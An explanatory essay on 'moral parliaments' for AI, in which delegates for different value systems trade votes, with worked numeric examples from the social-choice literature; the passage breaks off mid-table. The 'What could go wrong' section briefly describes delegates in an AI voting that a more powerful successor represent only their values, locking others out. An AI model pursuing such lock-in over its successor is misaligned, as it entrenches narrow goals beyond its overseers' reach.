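# Vote trading and lasting coalitions among value systems inside one AI

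## What a parliament of value systems is and how votes are traded in it

An AI system that acts for many people, or that makes decisions with moral weight, has to serve more than one value system. A value system is a moral theory or a set of goals, such as utilitarianism, which ranks actions by the wellbeing they produce, or Kantianism, which forbids certain actions whatever good they might do. Philosophers have argued over these theories for centuries without agreeing, and engineers have to design AI systems before the question is settled.

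Designers of an AI with several value systems can merge them in advance into a single formula that scores every action, and have the AI take the highest-scoring one. Or they can keep the value systems separate and give each one representatives inside the AI, which bargain and vote as decisions arise. Philosophers call this second arrangement a moral parliament and the representatives delegates. Delegates can trade votes, giving way on issues they care little about in order to win on issues they care about a great deal. Much of the case for and against the design depends on the results of these trades.

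### One formula or many delegates

The leading formula is called maximising expected choiceworthiness. Under each moral theory, every available action has a choiceworthiness, a number that measures how good the action is by that theory's standards. The AI also has a credence in each theory, meaning a degree of belief between 0 and 1. It weights each choiceworthiness by its credence in the theory, just as a gambler weights each payoff by its probability. It picks the action *a* with the largest value of p₁C₁(a) + p₂C₂(a) + …, where p is credence and C is choiceworthiness.

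Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, treat this formula as the main rival to a parliament and raise two standard objections. First, there is no widely accepted way to put different theories on a common scale. It is unclear, for example, how much lost wellbeing should equal one broken absolute prohibition. Second, a theory with enormous stakes can dominate the sum even if its credence is tiny. Their example is a theory on which killing an insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a person. Someone who thought this theory almost certainly false could still have to base most of their decisions on it. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, raises a similar objection about machine learning, where most systems optimise a single score. Such scores run into difficulty when an AI must pursue several independent objectives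 that cannot be reduced to one another.

The formula also handles compromise badly. Suppose an AI serves two value systems, P and Q. Option A is worth 10 to P and nothing to Q, option B is worth nothing to P and 10 to Q, and option C is worth 6 to each. With credences of 65 per cent in P and 35 per cent in Q, A scores 6.5, B scores 3.5 and C scores 6. The AI takes A, and Q gets nothing. With these values, C wins only when the credence in P is between 40 and 60 per cent. If C were worth 4 to each side, it would not win at any credence. Newberry and Ord use a diagram to make the general point that the formula tends towards extreme options and selects middling ones only in a narrow range of cases.

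### Seats, bargaining and Kira's dinner

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the parliament in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. Bostrom published a short sketch in 2009, and the report by Newberry and Ord is the first formal statement. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in it, in the simplest case one per percentage point. The delegates then negotiate, and can trade a vote on one motion for a vote on another, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise. They then vote, and the decision-maker acts on the result. No one has to compare theories on a common scale, because each theory's power depends only on its number of seats. A theory gains no extra seats by treating every issue as a catastrophe.

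*Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, quotes Bostrom's example of a person with 90 per cent credence in egoism and 10 per cent in utilitarianism. That person might give part of their income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly.

Newberry and Ord work through a smaller case. Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. The pork pie would benefit her most and the curry least. She divides her credence among four views, which are represented in a parliament of a hundred members.

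| View | Delegates | What matters on this view | Dinners it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare | 40 | Human wellbeing only | Pork pie |
| Vertebrate Welfare | 30 | Humans and animals such as pigs, with clams negligible | Linguine |
| Animal Welfare | 10 | All animals, clams included | Lentil curry |
| No Pork | 20 | An absolute ban on eating pork | Linguine, lentil curry |

If Kira followed the view she finds most likely, she would order the pork pie. If she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, she would order the linguine, to which she gives a 50 per cent chance. Newberry and Ord expect her parliament to choose the curry. Sixty delegates firmly oppose the pork pie, ten object about as strongly to the linguine, and nobody strongly objects to the curry, though few would put it first. The Animal Welfare delegates therefore have reason to talk the others out of the linguine,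 and everyone outside Human Welfare has reason to talk the others out of the pork pie.

Newberry and Ord call curry the most plausible result but admit that the example has too little detail for a formal verdict. Their caution is warranted, because curry would lose on rankings alone. The 40 Human Welfare delegates and the 30 Vertebrate Welfare delegates both prefer linguine, since Kira does better from it and neither group gives the clams any real weight. Linguine would therefore win a straight vote by 70 to at most 30. For curry to win, the ten Animal Welfare delegates must offer the others something, and they have very little to offer within a single dinner. If the parliament also faces a decision they hardly care about, they can give up their votes on it in return for curry. The curry result seems to depend on this kind of trade. Newberry and Ord do allow delegates to use their bargaining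 power across several decisions at once, although they leave it to common sense whether the parliament should consider single decisions or one large package.

### Bargaining as if a lottery will decide

Under ordinary majority rule, a bloc (a group of delegates who vote together) with 51 of 100 seats has no reason to offer other delegates anything. Newberry and Ord therefore favour proportional chances voting, in which each delegate casts one vote on each motion and each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. An option with ten votes in a hundred has a 10 per cent chance of winning, so even a large majority gains by persuading a small minority not to vote for an option the majority strongly opposes.

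A real lottery would sometimes pick an option that almost nobody supports. To avoid that, Newberry and Ord include a step from Bostrom's sketch, in which the delegates bargain and vote as if a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins.

Options A, B and C from above show how the pretence can change the outcome. Value system P has 65 delegates and Q has 35. If they all vote for their favourites, P's delegates expect 6.5 from the lottery and Q's expect 3.5. If instead all of Q's delegates and 50 of P's switch to the compromise, C, while P's other 15 stay with A, P's delegates expect 6.6 (a 15 per cent chance of 10 and an 85 per cent chance of 6) and Q's expect 5.1. Both sides gain, so both have reason to agree. C then wins by 85 votes to 15, so the AI does C, whereas the formula chose A.

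But P's delegates end up with 6, when their 65 votes could have given them A and the full 10. They made the deal because they were wrong about the voting rule. Newberry and Ord grant that members of a real parliament would see through the deception, at least over time, but reply that someone inventing an imaginary parliament can stipulate that its members don't. That works for a thought experiment, but an engineer who convenes the same capable delegates thousands of times would have to build in their ignorance and maintain it. Whether the rule would protect anyone if the delegates learned the truth is still an open question.

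Bostrom's 2009 sketch left other gaps. He wanted to forbid blackmail among the delegates but had not fully specified what counted as blackmail, and he had not defined who sets the agenda.

### The proposal reaches AI

Bostrom and Ord had in mind a person with unsettled moral views. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) is an early statement of the idea as a design for machines. An AI would simulate stakeholders with different values, have them deliberate, negotiate and vote, and then follow the outcome. Hendrycks's main reason is that committing a powerful system to any one moral theory is dangerous. A utilitarian AI might decide that humans use resources inefficiently and replace them with digital life, while a Kantian AI might follow its rules and do nothing for anyone's wellbeing. Even if everyone today accepted a theory, hard-coding it would perpetuate any mistakes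 it contains.

Dale and Saad also argue for a parliamentary approach to alignment in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, and suggest ways to develop and test it. *What is moral uncertainty?*, a page of review questions from an AI safety textbook, lists possible advantages of the approach over hard-coded values: adaptability to changing values, a tendency to compromise and more transparent reasoning.

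Hendrycks explains the gains from trade with an example from politics. One group wants more immigration and cares little about tax, another wants low taxes and cares little about immigration, and by trading votes both get what they want. In the AI version, utilitarianism has 40 per cent of the delegates, Kantianism 30 per cent and virtue ethics 30 per cent. The utilitarians agree not to replace humanity, on condition that the AI maximises human wellbeing, and the Kantians, who only want nobody to be killed, accept. Hendrycks judges that people would fare much better under this deal than under either group alone, which seems right. The deal has 70 per cent of the votes without the virtue ethicists, and Hendrycks does not discuss what they lose by it.

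### The terms of trade

Economists and political scientists have studied such bargains in human committees since around 1960, and their vocabulary also applies to delegates. *Trading Votes for Votes* (Casella and Palfrey, 2018) sets out the standard model. An odd number of voters face several yes-or-no issues. Each voter assigns a positive or negative value to each issue passing and zero to its failing, and judges an overall outcome by the sum of these values. Each vote is like a paper ballot that counts on only one issue, and voters can give these ballots to one another before the count.

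A small example illustrates most of the terms. Its numbers come from Riker and Brams's *The Paradox of Vote Trading* (1973), as presented in Casella and Macé's *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (2020), with delegates replacing the original voters. Each delegate has one vote on each issue.

| Delegate | Value if issue X passes | Value if issue Y passes |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | +3 | +3 |
| Kantian | +2 | −4 |
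| Virtue ethicist | −4 | +2 |

Without trading, both issues pass by two votes to one. The utilitarian gets 6 and the other two get −2 each.

A *vote trade*, or logroll, is the exchange of a vote on one issue for a vote on another. Here the Kantian can trade its vote on X for the virtue ethicist's vote on Y. Each casts the vote it receives as a no, so both issues fail and both traders rise from −2 to 0.

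A vote is *pivotal* if changing it would change the result. The Kantian's vote on X is pivotal because X passes by two to one. If all three delegates had favoured X, no single vote would have been pivotal. Casella and Macé stress a point that Riker and Brams identified, which is that when two voters trade and both strictly gain, each must have given up a pivotal vote. A delegate's bargaining power therefore depends on how close the votes are as well as on how much the delegates care about the issues.

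The *non-trader cost* is the loss a trade imposes on delegates who took no part in it. Here, the utilitarian drops from 6 to 0 without having agreed to the trade.

An outcome is *Pareto-inferior* if every delegate prefers the same available alternative to it. In the full six-issue example, each pair of delegates makes one such trade in turn, and all three delegates end up with 0 instead of the 2 each would have had without any trades.

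A *Condorcet winner* is an option that a majority prefers to each alternative in a head-to-head vote. If the Animal Welfare delegates think worse of pork than of clams, Kira's linguine is a Condorcet winner, beating the pie by 60 to 40 and the curry by at least 70 to 30. Newberry and Ord still expect the parliament to reject it, because head-to-head votes don't measure how strongly a minority feels.

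Sometimes no such option exists. In a *majority cycle*, majorities prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the classic example: one third of a group ranks the options x, y, z; another third y, z, x; and the last third z, x, y. Whatever this group picks, two thirds of its members would vote to replace it. Newberry and Ord count such cycles as a major theoretical defect of moral parliaments, but think some defect of this sort is nearly unavoidable in any method that keeps high-stakes theories from taking over.

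### What could go wrong

An AI's parliament would meet repeatedly, and its delegates might settle into one permanent majority. Majorities do little lasting harm while their membership shifts from issue to issue, but a coalition could become entrenched, meaning that the excluded delegates can no longer break its hold on decisions by offering better trades. In *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a contributor described an extreme form that had come up at two workshops in Boston. An AI is building a more powerful successor, and some of its delegates propose that the successor should represent only them. If they have the votes, the proposal passes, and the other value systems lose their seats and can no longer bargain. Participants at the workshops tried several voting systems and found none that reliably prevented this. Another contributor suggested that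 the delegates could all promise beforehand never to support such a proposal, but thought that some would refuse if they expected a chance to lock their opponents out first.

A bloc might also buy control by offering its rivals things they want now in return for their votes on other matters. Every sale would be voluntary, but the bloc could end up with a majority of the votes on every issue. Casella and Palfrey point out that this distribution of votes is stable, meaning that no group of delegates can gain by trading further, because the buyer already wins everything and the others have no votes left that could change a result. Trading therefore cannot lead out of this position, though their remark does not show that trading leads to it. The risk looks larger if delegates can trade something other than votes. One proposal in the forum discussion was to settle deals in units of total say in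 the parliament, which would let delegates sell control directly.

Trading can also go wrong when no majority is in control. Each trade benefits the delegates who make it, but a series of trades can end in an outcome that every delegate ranks below the one they would have reached without trading. Riker and Brams thought that occasional trading probably does good and that systematic trading is the danger. Delegates would trade systematically in an AI that referred all its decisions to them.

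## What delegates gain by trading across issues

A plain vote counts how many delegates favour a proposal but ignores how much each of them cares. Trading lets the strength of their preferences affect the outcome. To trade well, a delegate only has to compare issues by the standards of its own value system.

### Three proposals that fail one at a time

Suppose a parliament has three delegates with one vote each, and each favours a different proposal. A proposal is worth 5 to the delegate who favours it and −2 to each of the other two.

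If the delegates vote on the proposals one at a time, each proposal fails by two votes to one and every delegate gets 0. If all three proposals pass, each delegate gains 5 from its own and loses a total of 4 from the other two, for a net gain of 1. Separate votes therefore lead to a Pareto-inferior outcome, since all three delegates are better off when everything passes than when nothing does.

They can get there by trading in a circle. The first delegate votes for the second's proposal, the second for the third's, and the third for the first's. Every proposal then has two votes and passes. (Two of the delegates could do better still by passing only their own proposals and leaving the third out.)

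Suppose a parliament has N delegates, and each gains g from its own proposal and loses l from every other proposal. If everything passes, each delegate's net gain is g − (N−1)l, so they all benefit only if g is greater than (N−1)l. This condition gets harder to meet as delegates are added. If g is 5 and l is 2, each delegate in a parliament of three gains 1. Adding a fourth delegate turns that gain into a loss of 1, because each is now harmed by three other proposals instead of two. A large parliament that passed every delegate's favourite project would usually leave its members worse off, unless the projects did the other delegates very little harm.

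Each delegate can check the condition on its own scale. Suppose the first delegate's theory uses numbers a thousand times as large, so that its own proposal is worth 5,000 to it and each of the other two is worth −2,000. It still gains more than it loses, so it accepts the same trade. An AI that maximised expected choiceworthiness, with equal credence in the three theories, and took these numbers at face value would instead pass the first delegate's proposal and reject the other two, because the first delegate's losses from those two would far outweigh the other delegates' gains.

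Exaggeration doesn't help a delegate in a parliament where delegates trade votes. A delegate that treats every issue as a catastrophe isn't willing to give up its vote on any of them, so it has nothing to trade.

### Buchanan and Tullock's two claims

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made a larger case for vote trading in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), a founding work in the economic study of politics. They claimed that trading leads a committee to the Condorcet winner if there is one, and ends majority cycles if there isn't.

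An outcome here means a complete list of which issues pass and which fail. When the parliament has other issues to decide besides dinner, the delegates compare combinations, such as curry tonight plus a concession tomorrow against linguine tonight and no concession. A delegate's ranking of these combinations reflects how much it cares about each part. The first claim therefore doesn't count against trading, even though Kira's linguine was a Condorcet winner among the three dinners and the hope was that bargaining would produce the curry instead.

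The first claim has some intuitive appeal. If a majority prefers another combination to the one the committee is heading for, that majority has enough votes to bring it about. One would therefore expect trading to continue until no such combination remains.

The same reasoning works against the second claim, since in a cycle there is always another majority with a reason to trade. Whatever combination of proposals the three delegates above settle on, two of them prefer a different one. To end the cycle, something besides majority preference has to hold a deal in place. Delegates who feel strongly because they have a lot to lose could offer the others enough to stop them looking for a better deal, but they may not do so, and a later majority could always outbid the offer. Later theorists showed that neither claim holds in general.

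### Single decisions or one package for life

Delegates can trade only when the parliament has several issues before it. Newberry and Ord see a dilemma in this. If the parliament treats each decision separately, it can make a sequence of choices that every theory ranks below another sequence it could have chosen. The earlier vote on three separate proposals was a small example. Nothing in the procedure leads a delegate to concede an early decision it considers trivial in return for a later one it considers vital, even if the exchange would be better according to every theory.

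The problem shrinks as the parliament bundles more decisions together, and it disappears if the parliament meets once and settles everything in a single package. The designer would also no longer have to choose arbitrarily where one decision ends and the next begins. But nobody could work out what the parliament would decide. Twenty yes-or-no issues can be combined in more than a million ways, and a human life or an AI's working life involves far more than twenty. Newberry and Ord accept that the single package may be beyond reproach in theory while offering almost no practical guidance.

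Another problem with the single package is that the AI's credences in moral theories may change, and a plan fixed at the start would still reflect the old ones. To avoid that, the delegates would have to agree in advance on what to do after every possible change of credence, weighted by its probability. A parliament that meets anew for each choice doesn't have this problem, but its delegates can't trade votes on this year's decisions for votes on next year's.

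The philosopher Harry Lloyd illustrates what such a swap can be worth in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*. A decision-maker has equal credence in two theories and receives 100 units of a resource now and another 100 later. The first 100 can be spent on goods D or E, and the second 100 on E or F. The first theory assigns a value of 10 to each unit spent on D, 2 to each unit spent on E and 1 to each unit spent on F. The second theory assigns 1 to D, 2 to E and 10 to F.

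If each theory controls half of the resource at each stage and spends it on the option it ranks highest at the time, 50 units go to D, 100 to E and 50 to F, and each theory scores 750. If they agree to spend all of the first stage's resource on D and all of the second's on F, each scores 1,100. Under this agreement, the second theory gives up its half at the first stage in exchange for control of the whole resource at the second.

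This agreement depends on the first theory keeping its promise after it has received its side of the trade. The circular trade among the three delegates has the same weakness if the votes take place on different days. Once the first delegate's proposal has passed, it would avoid a loss of 2 by breaking its promise and voting against the second delegate's proposal. Delegates can gain from trades that are spread over time only if the AI's procedure enforces their promises or they expect to need each other again.

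### Giving each value system its own budget

The theories in this example trade through representatives, who are in effect delegates with budgets instead of votes. Lloyd proposes treating each theory as the owner of a share of the decision-maker's resources, in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in it. Each theory's representative can spend its share in any way open to the decision-maker or make contracts with the other representatives. Under this proposal, the decision-maker should do whatever these purchases and contracts add up to.

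Lloyd's main example is a banker who plans to give away most of her earnings. She has 60 per cent credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40 per cent in one that favours future generations. Under majority rule, the whole sum would go to global health. Maximising expected choiceworthiness gives the same result if each cause is five times as good as the other according to the theory that favours it. Lloyd's approach splits the money 60 to 40, which seems natural to many people. The minority theory's share doesn't depend on winning support from the other theory.

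*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, by Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, develops the idea into a "moral marketplace". Representatives make a deal only if each expects to do better than it would by spending its share alone. One of the paper's cases shows why they would want to deal at all. A donor is equally torn between a theory on which it is good for more happy people to exist and a theory on which creating people is gravely wrong. If each representative spends its half on its favourite cause, one half pays for a fertility programme and the other for contraception, and the two cancel out. Malaria nets do some good according to both theories, though they are neither theory's top priority, so the representatives agree to spend everything on nets.

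A share of the budget gives a minority some independence, but its bargaining power can still be slight. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) considers a similar conflict in which one side has £1,000 and the other has £1. The richer side may prefer to fund its own cause and accept the tiny amount of damage the poorer side can do, rather than compromise.

Many decisions, such as whether an AI should carry out an irreversible action, can't be divided like a sum of money. For such cases, Lloyd gives each theory a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals the credence in that theory, and the winner chooses the action. Before the draw, representatives can sell their tickets or agree on an action to take whoever wins. This lottery is real, unlike the pretended one in Newberry and Ord's parliament, so it doesn't depend on deceiving the delegates.

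A real lottery can select an act that the person thinks is probably wrong, which the pretence of a lottery was meant to prevent. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a person with 10 per cent credence in a theory that favours pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others, and 90 per cent in a theory that forbids it. They think the person should not push. Under Lloyd's rule, the person has a 10 per cent chance of pushing unless the majority's representative obtains the minority's lottery ticket in a trade. Whether it can do so depends on what else the two have to trade. Kira's Animal Welfare delegates faced the same difficulty over a single dinner.

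### Contracts about an uncertain future

Delegates who own shares can also insure each other. In another of Lloyd's examples, two theories each control 50 units of a resource now, and there is a 20 per cent chance that each will receive 50 more. The second theory's delegate might use the extra units on a good called J, and each unit used this way would lower the first theory's score by 16. The first theory's delegate therefore uses its present 50 units on the good that the second theory values most. In return, the second's delegate promises that if the extra units arrive, it will divert about 25 of its 50 away from J. On paper, the trade raises the first theory's expected score from 0 to about 36 and the second's from 100 to about 115.

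Lloyd does not think the decision-maker should always honour this contract. If the extra units arrive, he thinks they should go where the representatives would have agreed to send them had they known from the start that the units were coming. Under that agreement, the second theory diverts only about 5 units. Lloyd argues that a decision-maker should not let the "dead hand" of past evidence govern its choices, and he thinks the same goes for past credences. A decision-maker that has largely given up a theory should therefore give much less weight to that theory's old contracts.

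The revision makes sense for a person who wants to act on current beliefs, but it undermines the insurance. The first theory has already made all its concessions by the time the contract shrinks. Its expected score over both stages is about −33, compared with 0 if it had refused the deal. Lloyd's model avoids this problem by having the representatives believe that contracts about later decisions will be strictly enforced. They can keep believing this in a thought experiment, but delegates who sat in an AI's parliament for years would see contracts being revised and would stop making concessions for insurance, or at least concede much less.

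Lloyd's approach also has trouble with large packages. If the representatives can make contracts about every future decision, working out the best contract today means considering all those decisions. Lloyd concedes that the theory is complicated and suggests that people might use a rougher procedure in practice, which he leaves to later research.

### Bargaining from a fallback

Instead of using majority voting, the delegates can also bargain until they agree, with a rule specifying what happens if they don't. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Cotton-Barratt and Greaves (2023) treat moral uncertainty as a negotiation among parts of the decision-maker that are committed to different theories. They use a solution that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950.

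Nash's rule starts from the outcome if talks fail, usually called the disagreement point. For each possible agreement, it multiplies together the two sides' gains over that outcome, and it selects the agreement with the largest product. Kaczmarek and colleagues, who use the same rule to settle contracts in their marketplace, compare an agreement that gives two sides gains of 4 and 4 with one that gives them 2 and 6. The products are 16 and 12, so the rule selects the even split, although the total gain is 8 in both cases.

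Multiplication also removes the need for a common scale. If the second side's theory used numbers a hundred times as large, the products would be 1,600 and 1,200, and the first agreement would still win. Adding the gains would favour the second agreement by 602 to 404. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves adopt a version that also raises each side's gain to the power of the credence in its theory, so a theory with more credence has more influence.

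What a minority gets from such a negotiation depends heavily on the fallback. Take again the AI with 65 per cent credence in value system P and 35 per cent in Q, where A is worth 10 to P alone, B is worth 10 to Q alone and the compromise, C, is worth 6 to each. Suppose the delegates can agree either on one option or on a lottery between options. Nash's rule, weighted by credence, then gives these results:

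| If talks fail | Fallback values (P, Q) | Agreement | Expected values (P, Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The majority decides | 10, 0 | A | 10, 0 |
| A random draw, weighted by credence, decides who chooses | 6.5, 3.5 | 31 per cent chance of A, otherwise C | 7.3, 4.1 |
| Each side gets the value of its worst option | 0, 0 | 12.5 per cent chance of A, otherwise C | 6.5, 5.25 |

When the majority can impose A, Q has nothing to offer, so bargaining makes no difference. The random draw gives Q something to give up, and under the third fallback P also has a great deal to lose, so Q does better still. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves discuss both of these fallbacks, along with doing nothing, but do not settle on one. Lloyd reports that they doubt there is any fact about what would happen if the talks failed, since the bargaining is only a metaphor. In an AI with actual delegates, however, the designer would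 have to program what happens when talks fail, and that choice could matter to a minority as much as its number of seats.

Lloyd objects that Nash's rule penalises caution. Suppose the banker's health theory is so risk-averse that it values a guaranteed 36 per cent of the money as highly as a 60 per cent chance of all of it. With the random draw as the fallback, Nash's rule gives it about half of the money, even though it has 60 per cent of the credence. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's attitude to risk should reduce its share, and under his approach it would keep the full 60 per cent. He also points out that Nash's rule can't handle theories that depart from the standard mathematics of risk. To set the terms of a trade, he suggests a rule that needs only rankings. Each side ranks the efficient deals that leave nobody worse off than the fallback, and the rule selects the deal whose lowest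 position in any side's ranking is highest.

Plant puts more weight on the fact that the parties will meet again. In one of his cases, a person has 60 per cent credence in a theory that permits eating meat and 40 per cent in a theory that considers it seriously wrong. The first theory's representative could insist on meat, but Plant thinks it would often do better to accept a salad in return for something else, such as more charity work, because the other side could otherwise refuse to cooperate when it needed something later. He also assumes, however, that each side is entitled to its share of present and future resources. Without that entitlement, the second theory's representative would have little to withhold, and if the first could count on 60 per cent of the votes at every future meeting, it could choose meat each time.

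## Theory: how good trades can end in an outcome nobody wants

An outcome that "no delegate would endorse" can be one of three things, some worse than others. It may be Pareto-inferior, meaning that every delegate ranks it below the result without trading. That is a failure, since all of them would vote to undo it.

The outcome may instead be a compromise that is nobody's first choice. Option C in the earlier example, worth 6 to both value systems, was such a compromise. P preferred A and Q preferred B, but each preferred C to letting the other side choose. Reaching compromises like this is the main reason to have a parliament.

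Vote trading can also pass a package whose parts a majority opposes. In the example with three proposals, each worth 5 to a different delegate and −2 to the other two, two of the three delegates opposed each proposal, yet every delegate gained 1 when all three passed. If each proposal had been worth 3 to its supporter instead of 5, every delegate would have lost 1. Separate votes on the proposals would have the same results in both cases, so they can't show whether a package is beneficial.

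Packages can also do harm when they fail. Jones, Chervenak and Christakis (2023), in *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas*, construct a case with seven voters and nine issues, where each issue is worth either 1 or −1 to each voter. Everyone opposes two of the issues. Each of the other seven has four supporters, and each voter likes four of them and dislikes three. In separate votes, only those seven would pass, and every voter would gain 1. The full package of nine is worth −1 to everyone, so all seven voters reject it and get nothing.

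### Three good trades that leave everyone worse off

Riker and Brams's example ends in a Pareto-inferior outcome. The first two columns of the full table are issues X and Y, which the utilitarian, the Kantian and the virtue ethicist voted on earlier. Each number is the value to a delegate of that issue passing.

| Delegate | X | Y | W | Z | T | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 |
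| Kantian | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Virtue ethicist | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 |

Each issue has two delegates in favour and one against, so without trading all six pass and each delegate gets 2. The Kantian and the virtue ethicist then trade votes on X and Y, as before, and both issues fail. Next, the utilitarian trades its vote on W for the Kantian's vote on Z, which defeats W and Z. Finally, the utilitarian trades its vote on V for the virtue ethicist's vote on T, which defeats V and T.

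| Stage | Issues that pass | Utilitarian | Kantian | Virtue ethicist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trades | All six | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After the trade on X and Y | W, Z, T, V | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| After the trade on W and Z | T, V | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| After the trade on T and V | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In each trade, the two traders gain 2 each and the delegate left out loses 6. Every delegate trades twice and is left out once, so it gains 4, loses 6 and ends up 2 worse off.

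A delegate can't protect itself by refusing to trade. If the utilitarian turns down every offer, the other two can still trade on X and Y, which leaves the utilitarian with −4. Joining in brings it back to 0. All three would do better if nobody traded, but any two of them can gain by breaking an agreement not to trade. Riker and Brams regarded this as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which people who each pursue their own interest all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

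Uslaner and Davis (1975), in a follow-up also called *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, found that a version of the paradox remains under unanimity, when a single vote can defeat a proposal. In Riker and Brams's example, all six issues would then fail if nobody traded, and each delegate would get 0, although each would get 2 if everything passed. To pass X and Y, the virtue ethicist would have to give up its veto on X and the Kantian its veto on Y. Each of them would lose 2 overall, while the utilitarian would gain 6 without giving up anything. No pair has a reason to make such a trade, so the delegates stay at 0. Uslaner and Davis conclude that the paradox is inescapable except under very restrictive conditions.

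### Why outsiders bear a cost

A traded vote can change a result only on an issue where the traders disagree, so one of them loses on that issue and needs a win on another to make up for it. A profitable trade must therefore change the result on at least two issues, which requires each side to give up a pivotal vote.

Changing the result on an issue also affects delegates outside the trade. Suppose a parliament has 101 delegates with one vote each, and an issue passes by 51 to 50. If one supporter trades its vote to an opponent, the issue fails. Among the outsiders, 50 supporters lose and 49 opponents gain. In a parliament of any size, if everyone starts with one vote and a single traded vote changes the result, the change harms one more outsider than it helps. With three delegates, it harms the only outsider and helps nobody.

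This count leaves out how much the outsiders care. If 50 delegates with a slight preference lose and 49 with a strong one gain, the trade could do a lot of good. But the two traders have no reason to check whether it does, since they will trade whenever it benefits them both.

### The only possible Condorcet winner

In 1967 R. E. Park gave a short argument that, as Casella and Macé present it, removes most of the appeal of Buchanan and Tullock's claim about trading and the Condorcet winner. If an outcome goes against the majority's wishes on at least one issue, a majority would prefer to change that issue to the result it wants and leave everything else alone, so the original outcome isn't a Condorcet winner. The only possible Condorcet winner is therefore the outcome in which the majority gets its way on every issue, and a parliament reaches that outcome by voting without trades.

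Trading therefore can't lead delegates to a Condorcet winner they would have missed without it. At best, it can take them away from one and bring them back. In Riker and Brams's example, the only possible Condorcet winner is the outcome in which all six issues pass. But the Kantian and the virtue ethicist both prefer that X and Y fail, so the example has no Condorcet winner.

Park's argument applies when each delegate values every issue independently of the others. But a delegate might support a new power station only if the parliament also creates an inspectorate to oversee it. Changing one decision without the other could then turn a majority in favour into a majority against.

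Park also thought that trading could not settle anywhere else, because a majority would always reverse an outcome it disliked. Whether this holds depends on what the delegates may do with votes they have already traded, and the early literature was vague on such points. Ferejohn (1974), in *Sour Notes on the Theory of Vote Trading*, complained that the literature had many intuitive arguments and examples but few general theorems, and that writers could hardly agree on definitions.

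### When trading stops

Under Casella and Palfrey's rules, a traded vote belongs to its new owner, who can trade it again. Any group of delegates may redistribute its members' votes if every member would be strictly better off in a parliamentary vote held immediately afterwards. Trading continues until the vote allocation is stable.

Casella and Palfrey argue that trading can stop, even though each trade changes the results and creates reasons for new trades. They score each delegate by multiplying the number of votes it holds on each issue by how much it cares about that issue, ignoring plus and minus signs, and adding up the results. In Riker and Brams's example, each delegate starts with a score of 18. In every trade, it gives up a vote on an issue that matters 2 to it and receives one on an issue that matters 4, so its score rises by 2. The trading has to end because there are only three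 votes on each issue, so no score can exceed 54.

Larger groups can make trades that lower their members' scores, and trading may then cycle. In one of Casella and Palfrey's examples, four of seven delegates each sponsor a proposal that is worth 2 to its sponsor and −1 to each of the other three sponsors. The remaining three delegates like all four proposals, so each passes by four votes to three, and every sponsor scores −1. The sponsors then trade votes so that all four proposals fail, which raises their scores to 0. Two of them trade their votes back to revive their own proposals, which raises their scores to 1 and lowers the other two sponsors' scores to −2. The other two do the same, and all four sponsors are back at −1 with the votes they started with.

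Such cycles are possible but not inevitable. Casella and Palfrey proved that, from any starting point, at least one sequence of trades leads to a stable allocation. If every available trade has some chance of happening next, the delegates will eventually reach a stable allocation with probability 1. An AI could therefore break cycles by choosing at random among the trades its delegates are willing to make, although the proof gives no practical limit on how long this would take. If only pairs may trade, and they swap only votes that affect the result, trading always stops, whatever the order of trades.

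### How the whole group escapes the trap

Limiting trades to pairs leaves Riker and Brams's delegates stuck at 0. No pair can improve on that outcome, but all three delegates together can return every vote to its original owner, so that all six issues pass and each delegate gets 2 again.

Casella and Palfrey proved a theorem based on this idea. If any group may trade, including the whole parliament, every stable allocation leads to a Pareto optimal outcome, meaning there is no other outcome that all the delegates prefer. If there were one, they could reach it by trading, so the allocation would not be stable.

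But the original allocation in Riker and Brams's example isn't stable either. Once the delegates have their votes back, any two of them can gain by trading again, and the sequence can repeat forever. Casella and Macé give an example of a path that does end. In it, the Kantian and the virtue ethicist trade on X and Y as before, then trade with each other again on W and V. Only Z and T pass. The two traders get 5 each, and the utilitarian gets −8.

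Of the 64 possible outcomes, this is the worst for the utilitarian, which loses on every issue. None of its votes could change a result, so it has nothing to offer the others. The outcome is still Pareto optimal, because any change would make the Kantian or the virtue ethicist worse off. Allowing the whole group to trade prevents the delegates from settling on an outcome they all regret, but it doesn't help a delegate the others have shut out.

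### A majority that can't get its votes back

With three delegates, trading never leads away from a Condorcet winner, because two traders are already a majority and would have to prefer the new outcome. Casella and Palfrey proved that it is also safe when there are only two issues. With five delegates and three issues, it can fail:

| | Delegate 1 | Delegate 2 | Delegate 3 | Delegate 4 | Delegate 5 |
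|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value if A passes | 4 | −7 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| Value if B passes | 1 | 1 | −4 | 4 | −1 |
| Value if C passes | −3 | 4 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| *Total with no trades (A, B and C pass)* | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 5 |
| *After 2 and 3 trade (only C passes)* | −3 | 4 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| *After 4 and 5 trade (A, B and C pass)* | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 5 |
| *After 1 and 3 trade (only A passes)* | 4 | −7 | 1 | −1 | 4 |

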